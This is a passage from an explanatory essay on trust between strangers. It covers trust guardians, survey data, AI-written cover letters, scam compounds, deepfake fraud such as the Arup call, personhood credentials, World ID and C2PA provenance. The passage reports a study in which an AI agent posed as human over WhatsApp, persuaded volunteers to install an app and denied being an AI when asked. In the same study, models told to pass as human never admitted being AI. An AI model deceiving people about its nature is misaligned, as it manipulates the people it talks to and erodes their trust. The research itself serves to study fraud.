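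The threat of a law can also lead companies to create a private way to build trust. According to Edelman, the companies behind TRUSTe wanted an alternative to the privacy rules the FTC was threatening to write. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals like TRUSTe's, which postponed the law and left the seals without strict supervision.

Private checks and laws did not always arrive together. Tappan's agency grew for decades with little help from legislation, and eBay's ratings ran for more than twenty years before the FTC brought its first case over paid reviews on an independent shopping site. Where the two did arrive close together, the timing does not prove that either would have failed alone, since the same scandals often prompted both.

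### Who guards the guarantors?

Every repair in the table moved trust from one stranger to another. The sociologist Susan Shapiro argued in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) that this creates a problem with no final solution.

Her argument begins with the tasks people delegate to strangers, such as purifying water, testing medicines and investing savings. People delegate these tasks because the strangers have skills they lack, work in places they can't go, or pool money from thousands of people. The same conditions also make cheating easy, because a client who lacks the skill or is far away can't see what the stranger is doing with his money.

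Shapiro describes how clients try to protect themselves. They can refuse to delegate, but then they do everything badly themselves. They can spread their risks, which adds more intermediaries. They can deal only with people they know, but hardly anyone knows the managers of their pension fund. Or they can write a contract, which is hard for someone who hires a mechanic because he can't tell a worn part from a sound one. He can neither specify the work nor inspect it.

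When none of this is enough, people rely on what Shapiro calls guardians of trust. Some write codes of conduct, some decide who may enter a profession, some inspect, and some insure or act as guarantors. But guardians are also strangers, to whom people have delegated a task. An auditor knows more than the shareholders, uses judgement they cannot follow and works out of their sight. An accounting firm may also get half its revenue from one client, so an honest but unfavourable report on that client can be very expensive.

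Somebody therefore has to watch the auditor, and whoever does so needs watching too. "So who guards the guardians?" Shapiro writes. "Trust does."

Each added safeguard can also do harm. People with insurance may take less care, and professionals who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. Rules tight enough to prevent every abuse also stop experts from using the judgement their clients pay for. Guardians who control entry may favour their own class, race or sex, as many did in the growing cities. Some swindlers seek a licence or inspection, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector. Others invent a guardian, telling investors that their money is insured by a company with an impressive name, which is actually a shell with a logo like the federal deposit insurer's.

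Careless carriers fit her account well. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told people not to vote. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, signed them with an A. The FCC alleged that Lingo had made no effort to verify the caller ID information and proposed a $2 million fine. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers properly (Telecompetitor, 2024).

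Anyone who trusted that A rating was relying on Lingo, on the Governance Authority that let Lingo sign, and on the FCC to catch failures by either. The FCC (2024) rightly argued in its notice against Lingo that false attestations damage the whole signing system. The problem also went beyond Lingo. Five of those who commented to the FCC on call signing cited improper A ratings, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

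TRUSTe shows how a guardian can get worse over time. None of the 28 sites on its January 1998 membership list was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 on its January 2006 list were. Edelman applied recent safety ratings to the old lists, so the 1998 figure assumes that the sites had not changed since. The later members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software could install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver. None of the 3,416 complaints that TRUSTe had received since January 2003 led it to require a member to change anything.

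TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change something first. Both statements may be true, but they describe checks at entry, not the yearly checks that TRUSTe skipped. When regulators accused it of deceiving consumers, its chief executive called the problems isolated and said it had carried out reviews in a majority of cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit.

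Shapiro is right that the chain of guardians has no logical end, but lengthening it does not always weaken it. A guardian near the top has fewer parties to watch and can watch each more closely. A handful of browser makers could monitor the certification authorities closely enough to shut one down, which millions of web users could never have done. With so few guardians at the top, a mistake there also affects far more people.

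Overlapping guardians help only if they look at different evidence. Suppose two inspectors each miss a fifth of frauds. If they work independently, one fraud in 25 gets past both, but if they rely on the same forged document, one in five does. Shapiro describes overlapping guardians as a safety net in some cases and the start of a chain reaction in others. She also leaves open why people with so many chances to cheat so rarely do. The value of future trade is probably part of the answer.

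### Were villages really so trusting?

The idea that trust broke down and was then rebuilt might rest on an idealised picture of village life. According to The Hedgehog Review, Americans have been complaining for four hundred years that their communities are falling apart. Early twentieth-century sociologists in Chicago expected neighbourhood life to dissolve in the city. Some people now look back on those same crowded neighbourhoods as models of close community, according to The Hedgehog Review's *The Meaning of Cities* (2017), although they were strictly divided by race and ethnicity.

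The sociologist Claude Fischer tested the idea that city life weakens personal ties. His team interviewed more than 1,000 people in 50 neighbourhoods, from central San Francisco to small towns 200 miles away. They asked each person who would look after the house during a trip, whom they confided in and who had recently helped them. In *Of Modernity and Public Sociology*, Fischer (2020) sums up the result: people in cities and small towns had different styles of life but not different qualities of life. Small-town people relied more on relatives and neighbours, and city people more on friends from elsewhere and on groups that shared their interests. In his history of the telephone up to 1940, Fischer likewise found that Americans used it mostly to keep up with people they already knew.

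These findings rule out the claim that cities or telephones left people friendless. They are weaker evidence against the account of fraud and repair, which concerns the people one trades with. A San Franciscan with a dozen close friends still has to hire a plumber she has never met. Fischer himself found that city dwellers with full private lives could feel alienated in public places. The account also does not require villagers to have been kind. Akerlof's moneylenders knew their neighbours well and charged some of them 50 per cent interest.

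### Forgotten failures

Historians remember the Secret Service and the money-back guarantee more easily than schemes that collapsed, so a list of successful repairs could make recovery look inevitable. This objection is largely correct, because the table gives times only for problems that somebody at least partly solved, and nobody recorded the purchases that wary people never made. The five cases also cannot confirm the four tests, because the tests were drawn from them.

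The cases also include many failed repairs. Publishers issued more than eighty counterfeit detectors without stopping the forgers. Browsers stopped showing the company names that expensive certificates had put beside the address. Good mechanisms failed too. The Better Business Bureaus' privacy seal had stricter checks than TRUSTe's, and only 3 of the 287 certified sites that Edelman examined were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to be sure that its sites were more trustworthy than TRUSTe's. Reviewing each applicant was slow, and the bureaus had issued only 631 certificates. They then closed the programme to newcomers.

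Comparing two repairs for the same problem is more informative than counting successes. Both seals were available to the same websites, for example, and both eBay and Taobao offered escrow. Such comparisons give some evidence about which designs work, but they can't be used to estimate how often, or how soon, people will find a repair for a new kind of fraud.

### What surveys of trust measure

In 1972, 46 per cent of Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that most people can be trusted. By 2018 the figure was 34 per cent, and it was the same in 2023–24, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in One Another*. Trust fell even though licences, credit reports, brands and caller ID, which substitute for personal acquaintance, were available for much or all of that time.

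Answers to survey questions about trust are hard to interpret. The usual question offers a choice between "most people can be trusted" and "can't be too careful". *Trust Doesn't Explain Regional U.S. Economic Development* (Nowrasteh and Forrester, 2019) collects the criticisms. The political scientist Robert Putnam pointed out that a falling score might mean that people have become less honest, that respondents have become more suspicious, or that they hear more about fraud. Other researchers argue that "can't be too careful" measures caution rather than distrust. When they offered a separate scale for distrust, Americans came out as more trusting than the Japanese, reversing the usual gap.

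Survey answers about trust also predict behaviour poorly. In laboratory games, a player decides how much money to give a stranger, who may return some of it. Swedes and Tanzanians behave much alike in these games, although 74 per cent of Swedes and 41 per cent of Tanzanians say that most people can be trusted. Two surveys that asked Americans the same question in the early 1990s differed by nearly 14 points, more than the decline in reported trust since 1972.

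Nowrasteh and Forrester, of the Cato Institute, set out to discredit research linking trust to economic growth, so they stress the weaknesses, but they also report evidence on the other side. When researchers left wallets containing 50 dollars in various countries, people returned more of them where more respondents said that others could be trusted, with a correlation of 0.67. The evidence for the American decline comes from one long-running survey, but a separate Pew poll matches its latest level, so something has probably changed, even if nobody can say exactly what.

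Reliance on institutions is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in trust in the United States. Trust has risen by about 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, where people also rely on banks, brands and online marketplaces. Within the United States, trust is no lower in cities, at 35 to 37 per cent in the two most urban groups of counties and 31 per cent in the two least urban. Pew lists political polarisation, inequality and time spent alone among the possible reasons for the decline, but does not claim to have proved any. There are no polls from the nineteenth century, and *Tracing the Historic Roots of Generalized Trust* (Wellander and Sanandaji, 2020) discusses how hard it is to measure trust in the past by other means.

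A person can distrust most people and still buy from them, because a refund guarantee makes the seller's character less important. Declining trust in strangers would matter more if people also came to trust those who back the guarantees less. Pew finds that people who distrust others also tend to have less confidence in the police, news organisations and the federal government, but researchers disagree about which kind of distrust leads to the other.

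## Which signs of trustworthiness AI makes cheap to fake

Where nobody offers a refund guarantee, people judge strangers by what they can see and hear. An employer judges an applicant by her letter, and a clerk recognises her manager's voice. A widower decides that a woman who has written to him every evening for two months must care about him. The telephone and the early web hid the other person, but these signs stayed mostly usable because faking them well took time or skill. AI can now produce all of them quickly and with little skill. It also lets one sender write a different personal message to each of thousands of people at once.

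By Spence's rule, good manners stopped being a useful sign of trustworthiness once swindlers could learn them from a book as easily as anyone else. But no book could teach a swindler to sound like a particular finance director. Software can now produce both signs, which raises the question of how useful each still is.

### Cover letters

The most detailed evidence comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people hire programmers and other freelancers for small jobs. Employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Each application includes a proposed price and a short letter.

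The researchers collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to score each letter from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the job. One of the nine scoring questions was whether the applicant had avoided stock phrases. On a sample of letters, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

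Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the letters worked much as Spence described. Applicants spent a minute and a half on average reading the job description and writing. Those who spent longer wrote better-fitting letters and, if hired, more often finished the job with a five-star rating. A letter that was one standard deviation above average in fit improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by 26 dollars, on jobs that paid between 30 and 250 dollars.

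In April 2023 the site gave paying members a button that wrote the letter for them. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024 a letter one standard deviation above the average was worth only about 15 dollars, and its score no longer predicted how well the applicant would do the job. Employers had stopped treating the differences between letters as informative, even though scores varied more than before.

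To estimate the possible damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the information in the letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won 19 per cent fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14 per cent more. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. The figures show how far the damage could go on this one site if letters became worthless, but real employers still gave them some weight in 2024.

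In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications for programming and marketing jobs on the same site, over eight months around the button's arrival. The link between a letter tailored to the job and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent. It also weakened for letters written without the button. Employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so applicants who still wrote their own letters lost much of the benefit of tailoring them.

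Losses were smaller in other settings. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and Nataliya Langburd Wright with job candidates, entrepreneurs and evaluators, AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

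In the Empiricrafting podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill argues that AI can also make skill easier to see under some conditions. This could happen if the most able candidates benefited most from the tool. On Freelancer.com, however, the applicants who had written the most generic letters gained the most.

### A week of friendly messages

Long correspondence used to be good evidence of affection, because few people would write every day for two months to someone they did not care about. It also protected people from swindlers. Suppose a two-month correspondence takes a swindler 40 hours at 5 dollars an hour, and one target in 100 eventually loses 10,000 dollars. Each correspondence costs 200 dollars and brings in 100 on average, so the fraud loses money. If software can do the writing for 20 dollars, the fraud makes an average profit of 80 dollars per target.

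Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia had already cut the cost of building trust by using forced labour. They traffic people into guarded compounds and force them to befriend strangers online, then steer those strangers to fake investment sites. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on first contact and building trust. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said workers used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish or draft replies. The gangs had not handed over whole conversations to AI, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. Senior staff took over when it was time to extract the money.

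The researchers then tested whether AI could build the trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mainly through a university, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online and would involve chatting with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One of the two was an AI agent, software that could hold and start conversations without a person directing it. It made small typing errors, waited before replying and stayed offline at night. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each partner, and 22 finished the week.

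On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18 per cent (roughly four) for the human. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the excuse. One volunteer asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer her and believed its denial. In a separate test, the researchers told models from three companies to pass as human, then asked each model five such questions 20 times. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

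The experiment probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they had less practice than a real swindler and less reason to be charming. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some volunteers may simply have preferred. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending someone one's savings. But even if the AI had only matched the humans, a week of attentive messages would no longer show that a person had spent time writing them.

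### Imitating one particular person

A swindler who poses as a new friend can invent any character that appeals to the victim. Posing as an existing friend is harder, because the victim knows how the friend writes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on this difficulty. A questioner chats for up to ten minutes with two people who use false names. One is the questioner's friend, and the other is pretending to be that friend. The questioner must identify the real friend.

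The researchers first played the game with groups of three people who all knew each other. Questioners were right in 17 of 30 rounds, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. So the way a friend writes was weak evidence of identity even against a human impostor, at least in a ten-minute chat on a set topic.

They then built an AI imitation of the study's lead author. They gave it ten years of his conversations (about 434,000 messages), a personality test, notes on his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now retired, and each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

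The author's friends chose the AI over another friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds. When the AI played against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Both results could easily be luck, so it is too early to say that the AI beats human impostors or that it loses to the real person. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends said they had not suspected it.

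The AI was recognisable mostly because it overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and opening with "Yo bruh" three times. It also left out things that only a friend would care about. One questioner recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party.

The rules barred questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have ended most rounds at once. In ordinary life, asking such a question is probably the best quick way to check that a message really comes from a friend. It is less useful against a swindler who has broken into the friend's email, since the answer may be there.

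Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which AI imitations of a person failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Many people fall between these two groups, such as an employee who has met the chief financial officer twice.

### Voices, faces and the Arup call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, put together from pre-recorded material. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026), the fraud began with an email that presented the matter as a confidential transaction, followed by the video call and then messages outside the company's own systems. The employee transferred about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (25.6 million US dollars).

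Hong Kong police said that the employee had at first suspected the email, but that familiar faces on the call removed the doubt. In a real meeting, four colleagues who raise no objection give four separate reasons to believe that a request is genuine. On this call the same swindlers had faked all the colleagues, so together they were no stronger evidence than one. Shapiro's overlapping guardians fail in the same way when they all rely on one forged document.

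Recordings could not have answered an unexpected question. But the secrecy and the rank of the supposed speaker made it awkward to ask one, or to hang up and call the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory. Ashraf argues that this pressure matters more than the quality of the fakes. Ashraf is also promoting a protocol for resisting it, and the paper's model of such attacks is still untested. But the argument fits this case, since a call to a known number would probably have stopped the fraud however good the faces were.

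People cannot reliably spot fakes themselves. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis of earlier experiments in which people correctly judged whether something was a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) about 55.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If 10 of every 1,000 video calls were fake and people judged both real and fake calls with this accuracy, they would flag five or six of the fakes and about 440 genuine calls. A flagged call would have a 1.2 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 1 per cent for any call.

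AI has also made a relative's voice easier to fake. The man who told Edna Klobe in 1966 that her son was wounded had to pose as an official, because she knew her son's voice. Swindlers now copy the voice of a child or grandchild and call the family, pretending to be in distress. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues investigated, staff routinely used face-swapping software on brief video calls to convince suspicious victims that they were talking to the person in the photographs.

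### How much fraud is known to involve AI

Americans reported losing 20.9 billion dollars to internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first of these reports to count losses linked to AI (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of 893 million dollars, about 4 per cent of all reported losses.

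| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

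In business email compromise, a scammer poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, as in the Arup case. The romance row includes just over $5 million from calls that used the supposed voice of a relative.

The 4 per cent figure depends on what victims noticed. Someone who lost money to a friendly correspondent cannot know whether a language model wrote the messages, and the FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Other victims may blame AI for a fraud that did not use it. The true share is probably well above 4 per cent, given how routinely the compounds used ChatGPT, but nobody has measured it. Even where a victim reported AI, the fraud might have succeeded without it.

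Total losses are also much higher than the reported figure. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes two surveys from early 2026. In the AP-NORC poll of 1,133 adults, 58 per cent said they received suspected scam messages, calls or advertisements every day, and about 3 in 10 had at some point lost money or personal information to a scam. In a larger Gallup survey, only 13 per cent of those scammed in 2025 had told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission. Three quarters of those who had not reported thought it would not help them get their money back.

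The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this. It estimated the true loss for 2025 at 148.2 billion dollars, including 6.3 billion from frauds that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still 4 per cent and the estimate adds nothing to what is known about AI's part in fraud.

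Much fraud does not need AI. Reported losses rose from 4.2 billion dollars in 2020 to 10.3 billion in 2022, and almost all of that rise came before ChatGPT existed. Losses then took three years to double again, whereas one would expect faster growth if AI had transformed fraud by 2025. Without AI, though, they might have levelled off. One man told the Associated Press that a swindler had posed as an employee of his parents' small business and changed where the wages were paid, which would have taken only a plausible email. The business lost 15,000 dollars over three months.

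The figures for 2025 may still be a poor guide to later years. The compounds stuck with forced labour largely because AI cost more, and that price advantage shrinks whenever AI gets cheaper or the police raid another compound.

### Honest people use AI too

Distrusting anything that looks AI-made was a reasonable rule for a short time, but it becomes less useful as more honest people use AI. Suppose a person receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them fraudulent and all 50 written by AI. If 2 per cent of honest senders use AI, she gets 69 AI-written messages, and 72 per cent of them are frauds. If 40 per cent of honest senders use it, she gets 430, and fewer than 12 per cent are frauds. Even with a perfect detector of AI writing, she would then be wrong about roughly seven in eight of the flagged messages if she treated them all as fraud.

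Honest use of AI is growing quickly. On Freelancer.com, nearly two thirds of members who could use the letter-writing button tried it within five months. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. Some critics objected because the people at the other end of those conversations get no notice and cannot opt out.

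AI agents go further because they can send messages and buy things for their user without being asked each time. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to subscribers paying 20 dollars a month. According to Fortune, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Meta sells a rival called Muse, and CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

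A plumber may therefore get a polite enquiry, two follow-up questions and a booking from software acting for a real customer with a leak. A fraudulent enquiry could have exactly the same wording. If he ignores every message that seems automated, he loses genuine work, just as people who do not answer unknown numbers miss calls from the hospital. He needs to know whether a real customer is behind the message and will pay, and he cannot learn that from the wording.

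### The signs people turn to instead

City dwellers who could no longer rely on dress began to judge strangers by where they met them, and employers on Freelancer.com adapted similarly within months. As applicants' letters became less informative, Cui and colleagues found that the link between an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, and a reply from the employer grew 22 per cent stronger. They found no change in how many jobs were filled, how many were completed or how much they paid.

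This is the best evidence that a market can survive losing a sign. A reputation score is harder to fake than a letter because the site keeps it and an applicant can add to it only by getting hired. But the jobs can go to different people even if the market fills as many as before. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and the other facts on display explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability that the letters had revealed. After ChatGPT's release, 84 per cent of the applicants in their data had never won a job on the site. A good letter had been one of the few ways for a newcomer to show skill, so newcomers lose most when employers look at past work instead.

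In the *Labor market signals* experiments, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. This helps honest writers only if recruiters can tell which letters those are.

The experienced employers on Freelancer.com, those who had hired for similar work in the three months before the button arrived, adjusted most. Employers soon find out whether a freelancer can do the job. But a grandmother who hears her grandson crying on the telephone may get such a call only once in her life, and she has to decide within minutes whether to believe it.

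## Proving who or what sent a message

Software can copy a grandson's voice, but it cannot produce a secret it has no access to. Signed telephone calls rely on this too, since a swindler does not have the carrier's key. As AI imitations became convincing, engineers built more tools of this kind. Some prove that a real person is behind an account or a video call, and others record how a picture was made. So far they work best inside a closed group, such as a company or a family, whose members can agree to distrust anything that arrives without the proof.

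### One credential for each person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing which person. The paper's 32 authors, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere, thought AI could neither turn up somewhere in person nor break modern cryptography, and the proposal relied on both limits.

Suppose a tax office issues the credentials and a woman wants to join an online forum:

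1. She shows the tax office that she holds a tax number. The office checks that it has not already given her a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret, and the office signs a credential tied to it. The office keeps as little information about her as it can.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone computes a code from the secret and the forum's name. It sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that a valid credential lies behind the code without revealing the credential.
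4. The forum checks that nobody has used the code before and opens her account. A second attempt would produce the same code, so she cannot open another. If the forum bans her, it can refuse that code from then on.
5. On a dating site her phone computes a different code. The forum and the dating site cannot match the two, even if they pool their records with the tax office.

The proposal doesn't specify the cryptography, and computing a code for each site is one common way to do it. Friedman and Resnick had much the same goal for their carbon-paper envelope, which gave each person one lasting pseudonym in each community.

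Adler and colleagues preferred several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have power over everybody. If a site accepts five issuers, one person can open at most five accounts there, and a swindler who wants 1,000 accounts would need credentials from 200 people. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the FCC when it asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules. A limit of one comment per credential would have made that campaign impractical.

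The proposal also sets out its own risks. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on one would leave them out. Readers might dismiss the writing of people who decline a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An issuer could secretly create false credentials for its own use. The paper thanks an employee of Tools for Humanity, the company behind the best-known existing system, but states that it endorses no particular system.

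### World ID and the Zoom badge

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World ID. Its spherical scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that the person has not enrolled before.

World had verified 10 million people as human by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. The company's figure for April 2026 was about 17.9 million, of whom roughly 1.1 million lived in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The total grew by an average of about half a million people a month, but World had still verified well under 1 per cent of North Americans.

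Some larger counts include people who hold a World ID but haven't had the scan, and an ID without a scan is no evidence that its holder is a distinct person. Eightco (2026), an investor in World, announced in July that more than 39 million people had joined, but slightly under half of them had been scanned by an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found a similar gap earlier, when 12.35 million of the 26.1 million people with a World ID had been scanned.

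On 18 October 2026 World made its badge for Zoom video calls available to all of Zoom's business customers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a "3-way match", in which the software compares the face that the Orb photographed, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the person's picture, visible to everyone on the call.

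World advertises the badge with the Arup case, which is a fitting example because the swindlers could show the chief financial officer's face but could not have matched it to a live selfie and an Orb photograph. But the employee would have noticed the missing badge only if the real officer normally had one. A firm can arrange that for its own staff by putting an Orb in its office and requiring badges on every call about money, but it can't do the same for a supplier's staff or a customer's relatives.

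The match also has limits. A check lasts 24 hours by default and up to 30 days if the employer extends it, so someone who took over a worker's account during that time might keep the badge. The three images show only that the face on the screen belongs to a real person who enrolled, although Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the badge also signals that people are who they claim to be. If nobody on the call has met the person before, someone still needs to check the person's name and job title another way.

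It is too early to say how many firms will use World's badge. Torpey reports that World named no bank as a customer when it presented the badge to the financial industry. Its first partners included Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, but Pantera and Bain's crypto arm have also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence that the badge is worth having.

### Proofs for AI agents

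World's package for banks combines its app, the Zoom badge and a tool called AgentKit, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, AgentKit lets an AI agent carry proof that a verified person is behind it, and developers with a World ID could use a test version earlier in the year.

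Adler and colleagues suggested such proofs in 2024. Their example is a buyer on an auction site who sends several agents to make low offers so that the seller doubts what the item is worth. If every agent carries its owner's code for that site, the seller can see that the offers come from one person. The site can also suspend all that person's agents at once.

A plumber who gets a booking from such an agent would learn that some person is behind it, but not whether that person has a leak or will pay. The 2024 proposal acknowledges that a website will sometimes need to know exactly whom an agent works for, which requires a fuller system than personhood credentials.

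### Real people with credentials for hire

A real person can sell or lend a credential. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people prove that they are human and then hand the account to a bot. Workers are already paid a fraction of a cent each to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, on a bot's behalf. Issuers can make credentials expire or ask holders to prove themselves again periodically. World's selfie check makes a bought credential useless on any site that requires the check, unless the seller is there to show their face.

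Renting a credential is profitable only for some frauds. Suppose a credential costs 20 dollars to rent and the site bans the account after a few days. A spammer who makes 5 cents from each account would lose money. The swindler in the earlier example of AI-written romance fraud made an average of 80 dollars per target. If one dating account reaches ten targets before the ban, it earns him 800 dollars, far more than the rent.

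Scam compounds in Southeast Asia would not need to rent credentials, because they could force their captive workers to enroll using face or iris scans. A compound with 300 captives could obtain 300 genuine credentials from each issuer it could reach.

The privacy protection also helps swindlers. Because two dating sites cannot match their codes, a swindler banned from one starts with a clean record on the other. Linking the codes would expose him, but it would also let companies track every honest user from site to site.

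### What regulators objected to

World offered people its cryptocurrency to have their eyes scanned, and two authorities concluded that this undermined their consent. Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies in May 2025 to delete the biometric data they had collected there. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator told World to stop, calling the tokens "undue influence". Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had stopped the scans in May 2024 after finding the collection of face and iris images excessive.

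World told Spain's data protection agency in a January email that it planned to return to the country in early 2026. The agency's reply on 13 February, which reproduces the email, formally warned World that its iris scans could break European privacy law (AEPD, 2026). The warning was neither a fine nor a finding of wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*. World still postponed the relaunch, as MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports.

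Yoti stopped offering its digital identity app in Spain in September 2026 after a fine of 950,000 euros over biometric data, according to Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*. An appeal could still bring the app back.

World responds that it keeps no central database of people and that a signed copy of the Orb's photograph stays on the user's phone. Anyone can inspect its software. This is a serious attempt to protect privacy, but to refuse the same person a second credential, an issuer has to keep some record to compare with each new iris scan. If that record were stolen, people could not change their irises as they can change a password.

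Governments can enrol far more people than a company can. India's Aadhaar system has given identity numbers to more than 1.3 billion residents using fingerprints, iris scans and personal details, according to GARP (2026). An Aadhaar number identifies its holder, whereas a personhood credential is meant to conceal who the holder is. India's Supreme Court has ruled that banks may not require Aadhaar details to open an account.

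The best argument for personhood credentials is that the alternative may be worse. If websites cannot tell people from bots, many will demand a photo of every user's passport, and each site will then hold names, faces and document numbers that thieves can steal.

### Signed histories for pictures

People may also need to know where a photograph of a damaged car or a video of a politician came from. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which publishes a standard for provenance records.

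When a camera that follows the standard takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash into a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add another signed entry, for instance that someone cropped the picture. An AI image generator can sign a record stating that it made the image. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures, and checks whether the signer is on an approved list, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

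Secretly altering the picture breaks the match, but anybody can remove the record and leave an ordinary file. This often happens by accident, because social networks compress uploaded pictures and discard the attached data. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI-made video with a C2PA record on eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

Suppose 30 per cent of genuine photographs start out with a signed record of their origin and one in ten of those keeps it after posting. Then 97 of every 100 genuine photographs reach viewers without a record, so a missing record doesn't show that a photograph is fake. Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed every photograph they take since 2025, which increases the share that start with a record, but only the platforms can make more of those records survive posting.

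A valid signature can mislead too. A swindler can photograph a fake image on a screen, and the camera will correctly sign the photo as one it took. In September 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken. Nikon responded by suspending its signing service and revoking the certificates it had issued.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when the attached data is lost. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of an AI-made image, in a pattern that Google's software can recognise but people cannot see. Google designed it to withstand cropping and compression.

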